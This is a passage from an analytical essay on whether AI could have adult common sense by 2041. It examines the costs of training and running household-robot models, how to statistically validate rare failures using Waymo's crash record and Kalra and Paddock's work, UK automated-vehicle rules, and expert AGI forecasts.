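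Human correction is also expensive, and the expense continues after the robots go on sale. A model trained only on good demonstrations may not have learned what to do after it drops a towel behind the sofa. When it gets stuck, a person can take over and show it how to recover, and developers add the recording to the training data. These recordings are especially valuable because they cover situations the model couldn't handle.

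If a robot needs a person's help for 8% of its working time and the person costs $30 an hour, the help costs $2.40 for every hour the robot works. At two hours a day, that is about $144 a month, well under NEO's $499 monthly subscription. With 100,000 robots, people would spend 5.8 million hours a year operating them, at a cost of $175 million. This expense is bearable and would fall as the model improved. Physical Intelligence quotes a laundry-robot company that says its remote specialists' interventions have already improved.

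Remote correction works only for problems that can wait, though. An employee who connects by appointment can show NEO how to fold a fitted sheet, but can't help it catch a falling pan. The most dangerous situations are over before anyone can demonstrate the right response, so the model has to learn how to handle them from another source.

A company that trained the larger model from scratch twice a year for 14 years would spend about $26 billion on computing (28 runs at $940 million each) if computing never got cheaper. It probably would get cheaper, and most updates can be fine-tuning rather than full retraining. Companies can also share the expense. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which robot makers upload their own recordings and fine-tune a common model. Old recordings remain useful after retraining, at least until the robot gets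 a different hand. But retraining may make a robot worse at things it used to do correctly, as Waymo found with school buses, so each new version needs testing.

### Running the model beside the cooker

A trained model costs money to run whenever the robot is working. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. On the same assumptions, the model with 5 billion parameters would use an eighth of a data-centre chip and cost about 31 cents an hour. The model with 500 billion would need between 12 and 13 chips and cost $31 an hour. For a robot that works two hours a day, that would come to $19 a month for the smaller model and $1,875 for the larger.

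At the present price of $31 an hour, few families could afford to have the larger model monitor the kitchen. But if the price of computing halved every three years, that would fall to about $1.20 an hour by 2041, less than the remote operator cost in the earlier example.

Delay may be a worse problem than price. In Physical Intelligence's service, the model runs in a data centre and the robot has to wait for its response. A toddler walking at a metre a second moves half a metre during a half-second delay. If the connection drops, the robot gets no response. A car can't depend on a remote model either, because it may have to brake in a tunnel, where it could lose its connection.

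One partial solution is to run the large network less often. Black and colleagues' robot carries out 50 commands a second, but the model plans them in batches. Figure's *Helix* describes an earlier design in which a slower network interprets the scene and a fast one uses that interpretation to adjust the robot's movements 200 times a second. The fast network can correct a slipping grip at once. But if the child walks in just after the slower network has interpreted the scene, the robot may keep moving smoothly towards the wrong goal.

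Distillation, the teacher-and-student training that Waymo uses for its cars, puts more of the large model's ability into a small one. Developers run the teacher on many recorded scenes and store the probability p(a) that it gives to each action a. They then train the student to give similar probabilities q(a), by minimising

Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

This sum is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose a recording shows a driver stopping for a hidden officer, and the teacher assigns a probability of 70% to stopping, 29% to creeping forward and 1% to driving on. Ordinary imitation would treat the last two as equally wrong, because the driver did neither. By matching these probabilities, the student also learns that driving on is much worse than creeping forward.

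The teacher needs to process each scene only once, however many robots later use the student. On the assumptions above, processing 100 million sets of images with the larger model would cost about $174,000. So distillation is cheap, and it could lower the running cost a hundredfold.

A student network with a hundredth of its teacher's parameters usually can't keep all of the teacher's abilities. Training pushes it to match the teacher on scenes that are common in the recordings, so it may lose the ability to handle rare ones first. If so, a student could fold towels as well as its teacher and still ignore the pan handle. Developers can counter this by including more rare scenes in the training data, if they have them.

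### The hours that money doesn't easily buy

Most of these costs would make the project expensive but wouldn't prevent it. Companies already spend billions of dollars on computing, ordinary video is cheap, and running costs will probably fall. If common-sense understanding means being able to answer questions about the everyday world, developers are already paying most of the costs.

The difficulty of collecting recorded actions from rare situations could stop the project. A price per hour is misleading because most hours of housework are uneventful. If a certain kind of near-accident happens once in 10,000 hours, Wang's 10 million hours contain about 1,000 examples. If it happens once in 10 million hours, they contain one on average, with a 37% chance of none. Collecting 1,000 examples of the rarer kind would take 10 billion hours. At the prices in the table, that would cost $60 billion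 as video of people or $600 billion as robot recordings.

Developers can stage a dropped pan thousands of times, and each attempt might cost no more than an hour of ordinary recording. But they can't let a robot learn by trial and error with a real three-year-old near an open flame.

Whether this blocks the acting reading by 2041 depends on how many examples a model needs. If it can combine what it knows about hot oil, levers and small children, as the father does, it may need no recording of this particular accident, and large companies can afford the training. If it needs hundreds of examples of every rare combination, no likely budget will be enough. The cost condition will therefore probably hold if the generalisation condition does. Without that generalisation, cheaper computing won't make the claim true.

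## What it would take to validate common sense

A company might build a kitchen robot with all of an adult's judgement and still be unable to prove it. Parents who watched it for a week would see the same sensible behaviour from a robot that hands a child a hot pan once a year. If the fifteen-year claim is taken to mean that AI can act unsupervised, someone has to gather enough evidence to tell the two robots apart. How much evidence they need depends mostly on how rare failures have to be.

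### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. It gets through *n* trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Testers who want confidence *C* that the true rate is below *p* need enough trials that a system failing at rate *p* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of a clean record:

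e^(−*np*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*p*

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need about 3/*p* trials without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. That means 300 trials for a rate below 1 in 100 and 30,000 for a rate below 1 in 10,000.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to traffic deaths. The United States has about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

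One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Cars that are safer than human drivers would often fail the test too. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance.

A clean record only puts an upper limit on the death rate. Measuring the rate takes far more driving, because testers need to see many deaths. For a count of *k* random events, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√*k*, so measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 32 times as far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required distances, and that test driving alone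 could not show a car to be safe before its release.

Software engineers had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing of such software takes impractically long. They also rejected the popular shortcut of extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, were responding to requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. A single computer would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to demonstrate this rate.

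A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability than people tend to expect. Suppose someone initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, then watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failing. They should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

Testing is still useful. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically, but such a level may be enough for folding towels.

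### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

Waymo now drives far enough for some of these calculations to give useful answers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in five urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
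| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes implied by the published figures, and they assume the human rate is exact. The top row is based on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

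Waymo calculates the human rate from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injuries, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It doesn't make this correction in the other two rows, so they probably understate the human rate.

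The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) gives Waymo's crash rate as 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, perhaps because it is hard to judge consistently which minor collisions a person would report.

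As Streetsblog's headline suggests, one criticism is that the human average is too easy to beat because it includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims even when compared with people driving recent-model cars.

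Professional drivers would be another demanding comparison. A report by the New York group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program claimed that Waymo's cars have more crashes with a death or serious injury than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* disputes this, and its statistical argument is stronger. The report's 95% interval for Waymo was 0.003 to 0.040 such crashes per million miles, which includes the whole interval for the New York fleet, 0.005 to 0.015. Injury crashes of every kind are common enough to compare, and Waymo had 0.71 per million miles while the New York fleet had 2.15.

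Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. City Journal counts two fatal crashes, neither of which killed anyone riding in the Waymo. With two deaths, Kalra and Paddock's test would need more than twice the distance Waymo has covered.

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the city streets where they operate. It doesn't cover snow or freeways, and Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026.

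### Few crashes, repeated lapses

On 8 July 2026, two weeks before IIHS published its favourable study, NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the letter mentioned cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. Both findings can be true, because a lapse of judgement affects the crash rate only through a chain of probabilities:

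crashes per mile = situations per mile × chance of misjudging one × chance that a misjudgement causes a crash

Suppose a robotaxi meets a police officer directing traffic by hand once every 10,000 miles, misreads one officer in ten, and causes an injury crash in one of every 500 misreadings. In a million miles, it would meet 100 officers, misread ten and cause 0.02 injury crashes. A human driver who misread officers that often would soon lose their licence, but fixing the fault would lower Waymo's total of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by only about 3%, which is too little to notice in the statistics.

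A self-driving car can more than make up for such lapses by not getting distracted. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404. This difference accounts for nearly half of the total reduction in injury crashes. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against 169. The figures don't show why, but freedom from distractions such as phones should help especially at junctions.

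Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime of driving. This is reasonable for common challenges, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but not for the rare situations where common sense matters most, because they hardly affect overall crash rates.

A regulator may reasonably approve a car that misreads policemen if it saves enough lives at junctions, but that approval would not be evidence that the car has common sense. To find out whether it does, someone has to test it in particular kinds of situations and judge how it behaves.

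### Thirty million judged trials

Suppose the testers of a household robot list 1,000 kinds of everyday situation, such as a hot pan near a small child or a visitor at the door during a bath. For each kind, they want 95% confidence that the robot acts unacceptably less than once in 10,000 times. That takes 30,000 trials of each kind without a failure, or 30 million in total.

A much smaller test would draw 30,000 situations at random from ordinary life and show that the average failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. But a robot could meet that standard and still fail nearly one time in ten in one kind of situation that makes up a thousandth of the total. The average could therefore hide frequent failures in dangerous situations, such as those involving a hot pan.

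Even the larger test gives 95% confidence only for each kind separately. A robot exactly at the limit on all 1,000 would still pass on about 50 of them by luck. To have 95% confidence about the whole list at once, the testers would need about 99,000 trials of each kind, or 99 million in total.

The cost of 30 million trials depends on how realistic they are. Suppose each trial takes ten minutes, a robot with its room and operator costs $60 an hour, and three judges each spend a minute on the recording at $18 an hour. The simulation price below is also an assumption.

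| Type of trial | Cost of one | Cost of 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with an automatic grader | $0.10 | $3 million |
| Simulated, with three human judges | $1.00 | $30 million |
| Real robot, with three human judges | $10.90 | $327 million |

A large company could pay any of these bills once. The time needed is also manageable, since 1,000 robots working day and night would finish in about seven months. But the real trials would have to replace the three-year-old with a doll, which wouldn't reach for the handle as a child might.

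### Who marks the trials

Human judges make mistakes, and even rare mistakes matter when the failure rate being tested is this low. Suppose three judges decide each trial by majority, and each judge marks 1% of trials wrongly, at random. The majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000, which is three times the failure rate the testers want to rule out. A perfect robot would then collect about nine false failures in every 30,000 trials. The testers can correct most of these by sending each reported failure to a larger panel, which adds little work because there are few reported failures.

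A larger panel doesn't help when people disagree about manners and obligations. In those cases, the testers could adopt a rule that an action counts as a failure only if a large majority of adults in a stated population would reject it.

Someone still has to choose the population and the size of the majority, and those choices can decide whether a robot passes. If a failure requires 90% of adults to object, an action that 80% object to doesn't count as one. The manufacturer would benefit from a lenient rule, so a regulator or an insurer would be a more credible choice to set it. Families would also need to be able to set stricter rules at home, since parents differ over how near the cooker a child may stand.

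### Updates, rare cases and unreliable graders

All this evidence applies to one version of the robot. An update can break behaviour that used to work, as a Waymo update did with school buses, so strictly speaking, each new version needs its own 30 million trials.

Waymo's crash comparison combines all the software versions its cars have used, because splitting the miles would make each result less certain. Quartz (2026) reports more than 220 million miles up to March, so the fleet was driving about four million miles a week by the summer. At that rate, under four weeks without a serious-injury crash could be enough to show that a new version has fewer of them than human drivers. Doing the same for deaths would take about 16 months, and Waymo will have changed the software many times by then.

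Rare cases pose a different problem, which Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long stressed. Suppose a car meets one situation it can't handle in every million miles, and engineers fix each kind of situation after it first occurs. If there are only ten kinds, all equally common, 50 million miles will reveal nearly all of them. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, the same distance will reveal only about 50, and fixing them will lower the failure rate by about 0.05%. The car's initial failure rate is the same in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how much the next year of fixes will help. The list of 1,000 household situations has the same weakness, because it includes only situations that somebody thought of.

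Simulators and automatic graders would make the trials cheap, but they need validating too. If a grader misses a share *m* of all failures, at random, a clean record must run to 3/(*p*(1 − *m*)) trials. Missing half the failures would therefore double the number of trials, which would be manageable. A grader with the same blind spot as the robot would be a worse problem. If the developers trained both on the same videos, and neither has learned that oil stays hot after the gas goes off, the grader will approve all the resulting mistakes, and no number of trials will reveal them.

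To show that a grader misses fewer than 1% of failures, testers could give it 300 known failures and check that it catches every one, but the known failures have to resemble the unknown ones. Testers could similarly check a simulator by repeating some of its trials in real rooms. If the simulator gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, however, confirming that directly takes tens of thousands of real trials of the same kind, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers can more easily check parts of the simulator, such as how oil spills or how far a pan slides, but they have no comparable check for how a simulated toddler behaves.

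### Getting by with fewer trials

Developers don't have to share the formula's starting assumption of complete ignorance. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a participant who co-wrote a reply to Kalra and Paddock argues that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, so the useful question is how much the car's driving record adds to the confidence people already had.

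The effect can be large. Suppose assessors think there is a 90% chance that a car has a tenth of the death rate of human drivers, and a 10% chance that it has three times their rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it has the higher rate falls to about 0.5%. If they had started with a 50% chance of the higher rate, it would fall only to about 4%. The example favours the method because it ignores the possibility that the car is slightly worse than human drivers, and 100 million miles without a death would hardly change the probability of that. The co-author accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. This dependence is a weakness when assessing a learned household robot, because nobody can inspect its judgement.

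Evidence from earlier versions can also carry over to new ones. If a company has stored its 30 million simulated trials, it can run the new version through all of them and send the judges only those in which the robot acts differently than before. If that happens in 1% of trials, the judges have 300,000 to mark instead of 30 million. This looks like the best answer to the problem of updates, provided the simulator is sound.

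Another approach is to add a separate safety check, such as a device that shuts off the gas when no adult is in the room. If the robot leaves the gas on once in 1,000 times and the device fails once in 1,000, the two together fail once in a million, and each needs only 3,000 clean trials. But that calculation assumes they fail independently. If whatever confuses the robot also confuses the device one time in ten, they fail together once in 10,000. Butler and Finelli's negative conclusion covered systems with independent back-ups, and they identified independence as the key assumption. The safest checks are simple ones that don't depend on understanding the scene, such as a limit on the arm's force. Because they don't understand the scene, they can't judge what is happening in it, as Waymo's checking layer shows.

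Staged release spreads the testing over time. A company could first sell a robot that works only while an adult is in the room, then allow it to work alone in a room without children, and only later let it near a child and a cooker. If 100,000 robots each met one situation a day worth judging, they would accumulate 30 million in 300 days. These would be real situations, occurring as often as they do in everyday life, so common kinds would have far more than 30,000 trials and rare ones far fewer. The early stages also leave out the most important evidence, because when a parent in the room moves a pan, nobody finds out what the robot would have done otherwise.

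Another argument for early release applies to driving. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that putting slightly better-than-human cars on the road soon would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones, because people keep crashing in the meantime. The argument is weaker for kitchen robots, because the alternative is usually a parent, and few parents pose as much danger in the kitchen as drunk drivers do on the road.

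Developers can combine all this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They divide a main claim into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Waymo's main claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company assesses every new version against set criteria before release, and afterwards uses the crash statistics to check that process.

A safety case for the father's kitchen might include claims that the arm can't swing hard enough to hurt a child, that the robot detects children reliably, and that it moves hot pans out of their reach. Engineers could support each of these claims with a manageable number of trials. But the case would also need the claim that the robot will notice what matters in situations nobody listed, which is the claim that it has common sense. Dividing the rest of the argument into parts doesn't make that claim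 any easier to support. A company can avoid needing it by restricting the robot's job, but then the robot isn't doing what the unsupervised reading requires.

### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 writes a standard for judgement into law. It requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the law already holds human drivers to the careful and competent standard. This standard is stricter than the average that Waymo uses, because that average includes careless and drunk drivers.

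The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains a draft of the principles. There are ten, and several address failures that Waymo's cars had that year. Under the draft, vehicles should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, respond safely to instructions from the emergency services, and take "contextually appropriate action" to avoid hazards.

The draft sets no numerical target. The department reasoned that British trials will be too small for some years to give statistically significant results, and that crash figures arrive too late to inform decisions on whether to authorise a vehicle. It wants assessors to judge behaviour instead, in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, modelled on a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner.

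Judging behaviour avoids the need for hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but it assumes that good driving in the test predicts good driving elsewhere, which is a much safer assumption for people than for machines. An examiner can pass a learner after less than an hour because a person will almost certainly know, without being tested on it, that an officer's order still applies when a lorry hides the officer. A car that drives perfectly for the same hour gives no such assurance, so British assessors will need to test it in many more situations, including unusual ones, and the draft doesn't specify how many.

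The draft is stricter about comparisons with people. Any human driving data a company uses to support its case should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's current benchmark would probably not qualify. Waymo's explanation is that mileage figures for such drivers don't exist.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) says that the department must now analyse the responses, that Parliament must approve the final text, and that a consultation on the remaining rules is due around the turn of the year. Wider deployment is expected from 2027, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A United Nations regulation with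 a similar standard may come into force early in 2027. It would require manufacturers to submit a safety case and have their test methods, including simulators, evaluated.

The Act applies only to vehicles. To approve a kitchen robot in a similar way, a government would need a comparable list of what careful and competent adults do around small children, and people agree less about that than about the Highway Code.

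## What forecasts say about the years to 2041

Forecasters have said when they expect machines to beat people at every task, match professionals at office work, or fold laundry. Hardly anyone has asked them when a robot will cope with several everyday demands at once, such as a hot pan, a small child and a doorbell. Whether their forecasts are evidence about common sense depends on how closely each milestone is related to it.

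### Four substitutes for the question

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, questioning researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but uses answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of those invited replied. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence.

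Two other groups ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views that a panel of AI experts and people with good forecasting records gave in April and May 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' predictions.

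| Milestone | What has to happen | Even odds by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | Portfolio |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | Portfolio |
| AGI, expert panel | A commercial system beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
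| First general AI system | One system passes a long Turing test with hostile questioners, does well on academic and programming questions, and assembles a model car from instructions | October 2032 (as of July 2026) | Metaculus |

The first milestone is the most useful for the acting reading. "Every task" includes frying onions beside a three-year-old, so the machines would have to behave sensibly in kitchens. (AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and some may have counted childminding among them.) Meeting the milestone takes more than common sense, because machines must also outperform surgeons and mathematicians. Even odds of reaching it by 2042 therefore imply at least even odds that some machine will act with an adult's common sense by then, though that machine needn't be an end-to-end multimodal model.

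The expert panel's AGI doesn't have to handle physical objects, so its date is more relevant to the reading in which a model only has to answer questions. But it would have to outperform nine in ten lawyers at law, which few adults could do, so the standard is much higher than common sense. The 2050 date is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If they do agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will be by 2039 and a 50% chance that it will be by 2050. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, although medians from separate questions may not combine exactly.

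The model car on Metaculus tests dexterity and the ability to follow instructions. Nobody walks in halfway through and reaches for the glue.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) bases its forecast on measured performance, though only for written answers. Experienced workers judged how well language models did more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates on most text tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030. Success here means only "minimally sufficient" quality, and the tasks come from a government list of occupations, but everyday questions are probably no harder.

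### Why the survey dates are soft

The gap between 2042 and 2098 is a reason to be cautious about quoting either date. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe a similar gap in the previous round, but they don't know the reason for it. Respondents may have thought more about physical work when the question included occupations such as surgeon and lorry driver, or they may have been forecasting when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

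In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Although these are two ways of asking about the same beliefs, the first group's even-odds date was 17 years away, at about 2040 and just inside the fifteen-year window, while the second group's was 34 years away, at about 2057.

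The published date also depends on curve-fitting. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through each person's three answers, averages all the curves, and finds the year in which the average crosses 50%. That year may be one that nobody named. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) says that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

Forecasts have also changed quickly. According to Portfolio, the even-odds year for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The December 2024 answers predate most of the models and robots that people would now ask about. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less in the places AI Impacts recruits from. Both points suggest a new survey would give an earlier date, though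 nobody can tell how much earlier.

### Laundry, wiring and the need for a breakthrough

For some physical jobs, respondents in 2023 estimated when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the job in under a year if it chose to. They gave at least even odds within ten years, by about 2033, for folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker. Their estimate for wiring a new home was 17 years, or about 2040.

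Folding a shirt requires little contextual judgement. Wiring a house requires more, but a new house is usually empty and the electrician has a plan. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, and none of those they highlight involves looking after anyone. So the forecast date for wiring a house roughly indicates when researchers expected robots to do skilled manual work in unfamiliar buildings, but it has little bearing on whether those robots would notice a toddler.

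The claim also requires today's methods to be enough, and researchers are more doubtful about that. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The news site Cybernews put a similar question to 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. The wording and the samples differ and the Cybernews poll was small, so the lower figure doesn't show that doubt is fading.

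Someone can believe that AGI requires a breakthrough and still expect it soon. In the same poll, 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 of the 103 gave one of those early answers and also said that a breakthrough was necessary. Some of them may think the breakthrough has already happened, and others may expect it soon. If the second group is right, machines could have common sense by 2031, but the claim about today's models would still be false.

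### Early dates and late ones

The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collects several from late 2024 and 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the AGI era might be starting, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. All three executives run companies that need investors, and none of them was talking specifically about common-sense understanding of the everyday world.

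Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, made a forecast much closer to the question. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave 2030 as his median date for robots that can run a household entirely by themselves. His main reason, much like Goldberg's, was that robots already on sale will gather the training data. Levine also has a company to fund, which gives him a reason to be optimistic, but he knows better than most people how often robots fail.

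In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who doesn't sell AI models, gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks models already have the intellect, since they can answer questions in quantum physics, but mostly lack persistence and awareness of their situation, which both seem to him to be improving fast. He would expect a later date if models turned out to need a way to keep learning on the job that written notes can't replace. Being unable to learn this way would also limit a household robot, because its training data wouldn't include a family's rules about the cooker.

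AI that does AI research could bring all these dates forward. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Such a speed-up would make the fifteen-year claim more likely to hold on its broadest reading, which allows any learned successor. It might not help on the same-recipe reading, because automated researchers might start by replacing the recipe.

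Among the well-known sceptics, only the roboticist Rodney Brooks has given a date far beyond 2041. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), he reasoned that a machine with general human abilities could drive a car, so AGI can't arrive before fully self-driving cars do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, had just said that driverless cars would join the roads gradually over 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long, and his own guess was 2300.

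The argument is logically sound, but its premise is doubtful. Urmson's 30 to 50 years may refer to how long self-driving cars would take to spread, which depends on factories, prices and laws as well as on ability. In other interviews he expected small deployments within five years. Brooks rejected this reading and said that the ability to drive anywhere without human help would take decades. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 supports Brooks's view, as does the lack of any company offering a car that can drive itself everywhere. Still, a car can be kept off a road for reasons unrelated to its understanding, so the spread of self-driving cars sets no firm limit on when a machine could have common sense. In 2025, Brooks also argued that humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from video because video doesn't record touch.

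The other sceptics are less opposed to the claim than their reputations suggest. LeCun rejects language models as a route to human-like intelligence, but he expects his own learned models to succeed. Marcus doubts both the method and the early dates. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet against AGI by 2029, but the bet did not cover the remaining 12 years to 2041.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, or around 2035. He is cautious because going from 90% to 99% reliability takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, a pattern he calls the march of nines. He recalled, with some uncertainty, that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years.

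The rule gives a surprisingly hopeful forecast for Figure's household robots, which failed 44% of their trials in 2026. Reaching one failure in 10,000 means cutting failures by a factor of 4,400, or about 3.6 nines. At Tesla's pace that would take six to nine years, so robots would become reliable at tidying rooms between 2033 and 2036. This assumes that progress in housework resembles progress in driving. It also covers only the kinds of job in Figure's trials, so a robot that tidies toys reliably could still fail often at jobs beside the cooker.

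### Promises missed and forecasts overtaken

Self-driving cars are the standard warning against early dates. Brooks lists several that Musk missed:

- In 2015 he predicted complete autonomy for Teslas by 2017.
- In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017.
- In 2017 he said that people would be able to sleep in their self-driving Teslas in about two years.
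- In 2019 he promised a million cars by 2020 that would need no human attention.

Brooks publicly predicted that there would be no truly autonomous Tesla taxis at the end of 2020, and he was right. Six years later, Texas had about 1,500 autonomous Teslas on its register.

Forecasts about benchmarks, by contrast, have often underestimated AI's progress. According to Gizmodo, experts predicted in 2022 that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while forecasters with good track records predicted 2035. A Google system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

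In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert takes. The figure was an hour and a half at the time, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

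People may underestimate progress on computer-based tasks and overestimate it on physical ones such as driving. A good reason to expect this is that a program can check proofs or code thousands of times an hour, and a wrong answer hurts nobody, whereas a car or a robot has to deal with rare situations in which a mistake does harm. If so, forecasts for the answering reading should move earlier, and those for the acting and unsupervised readings later.

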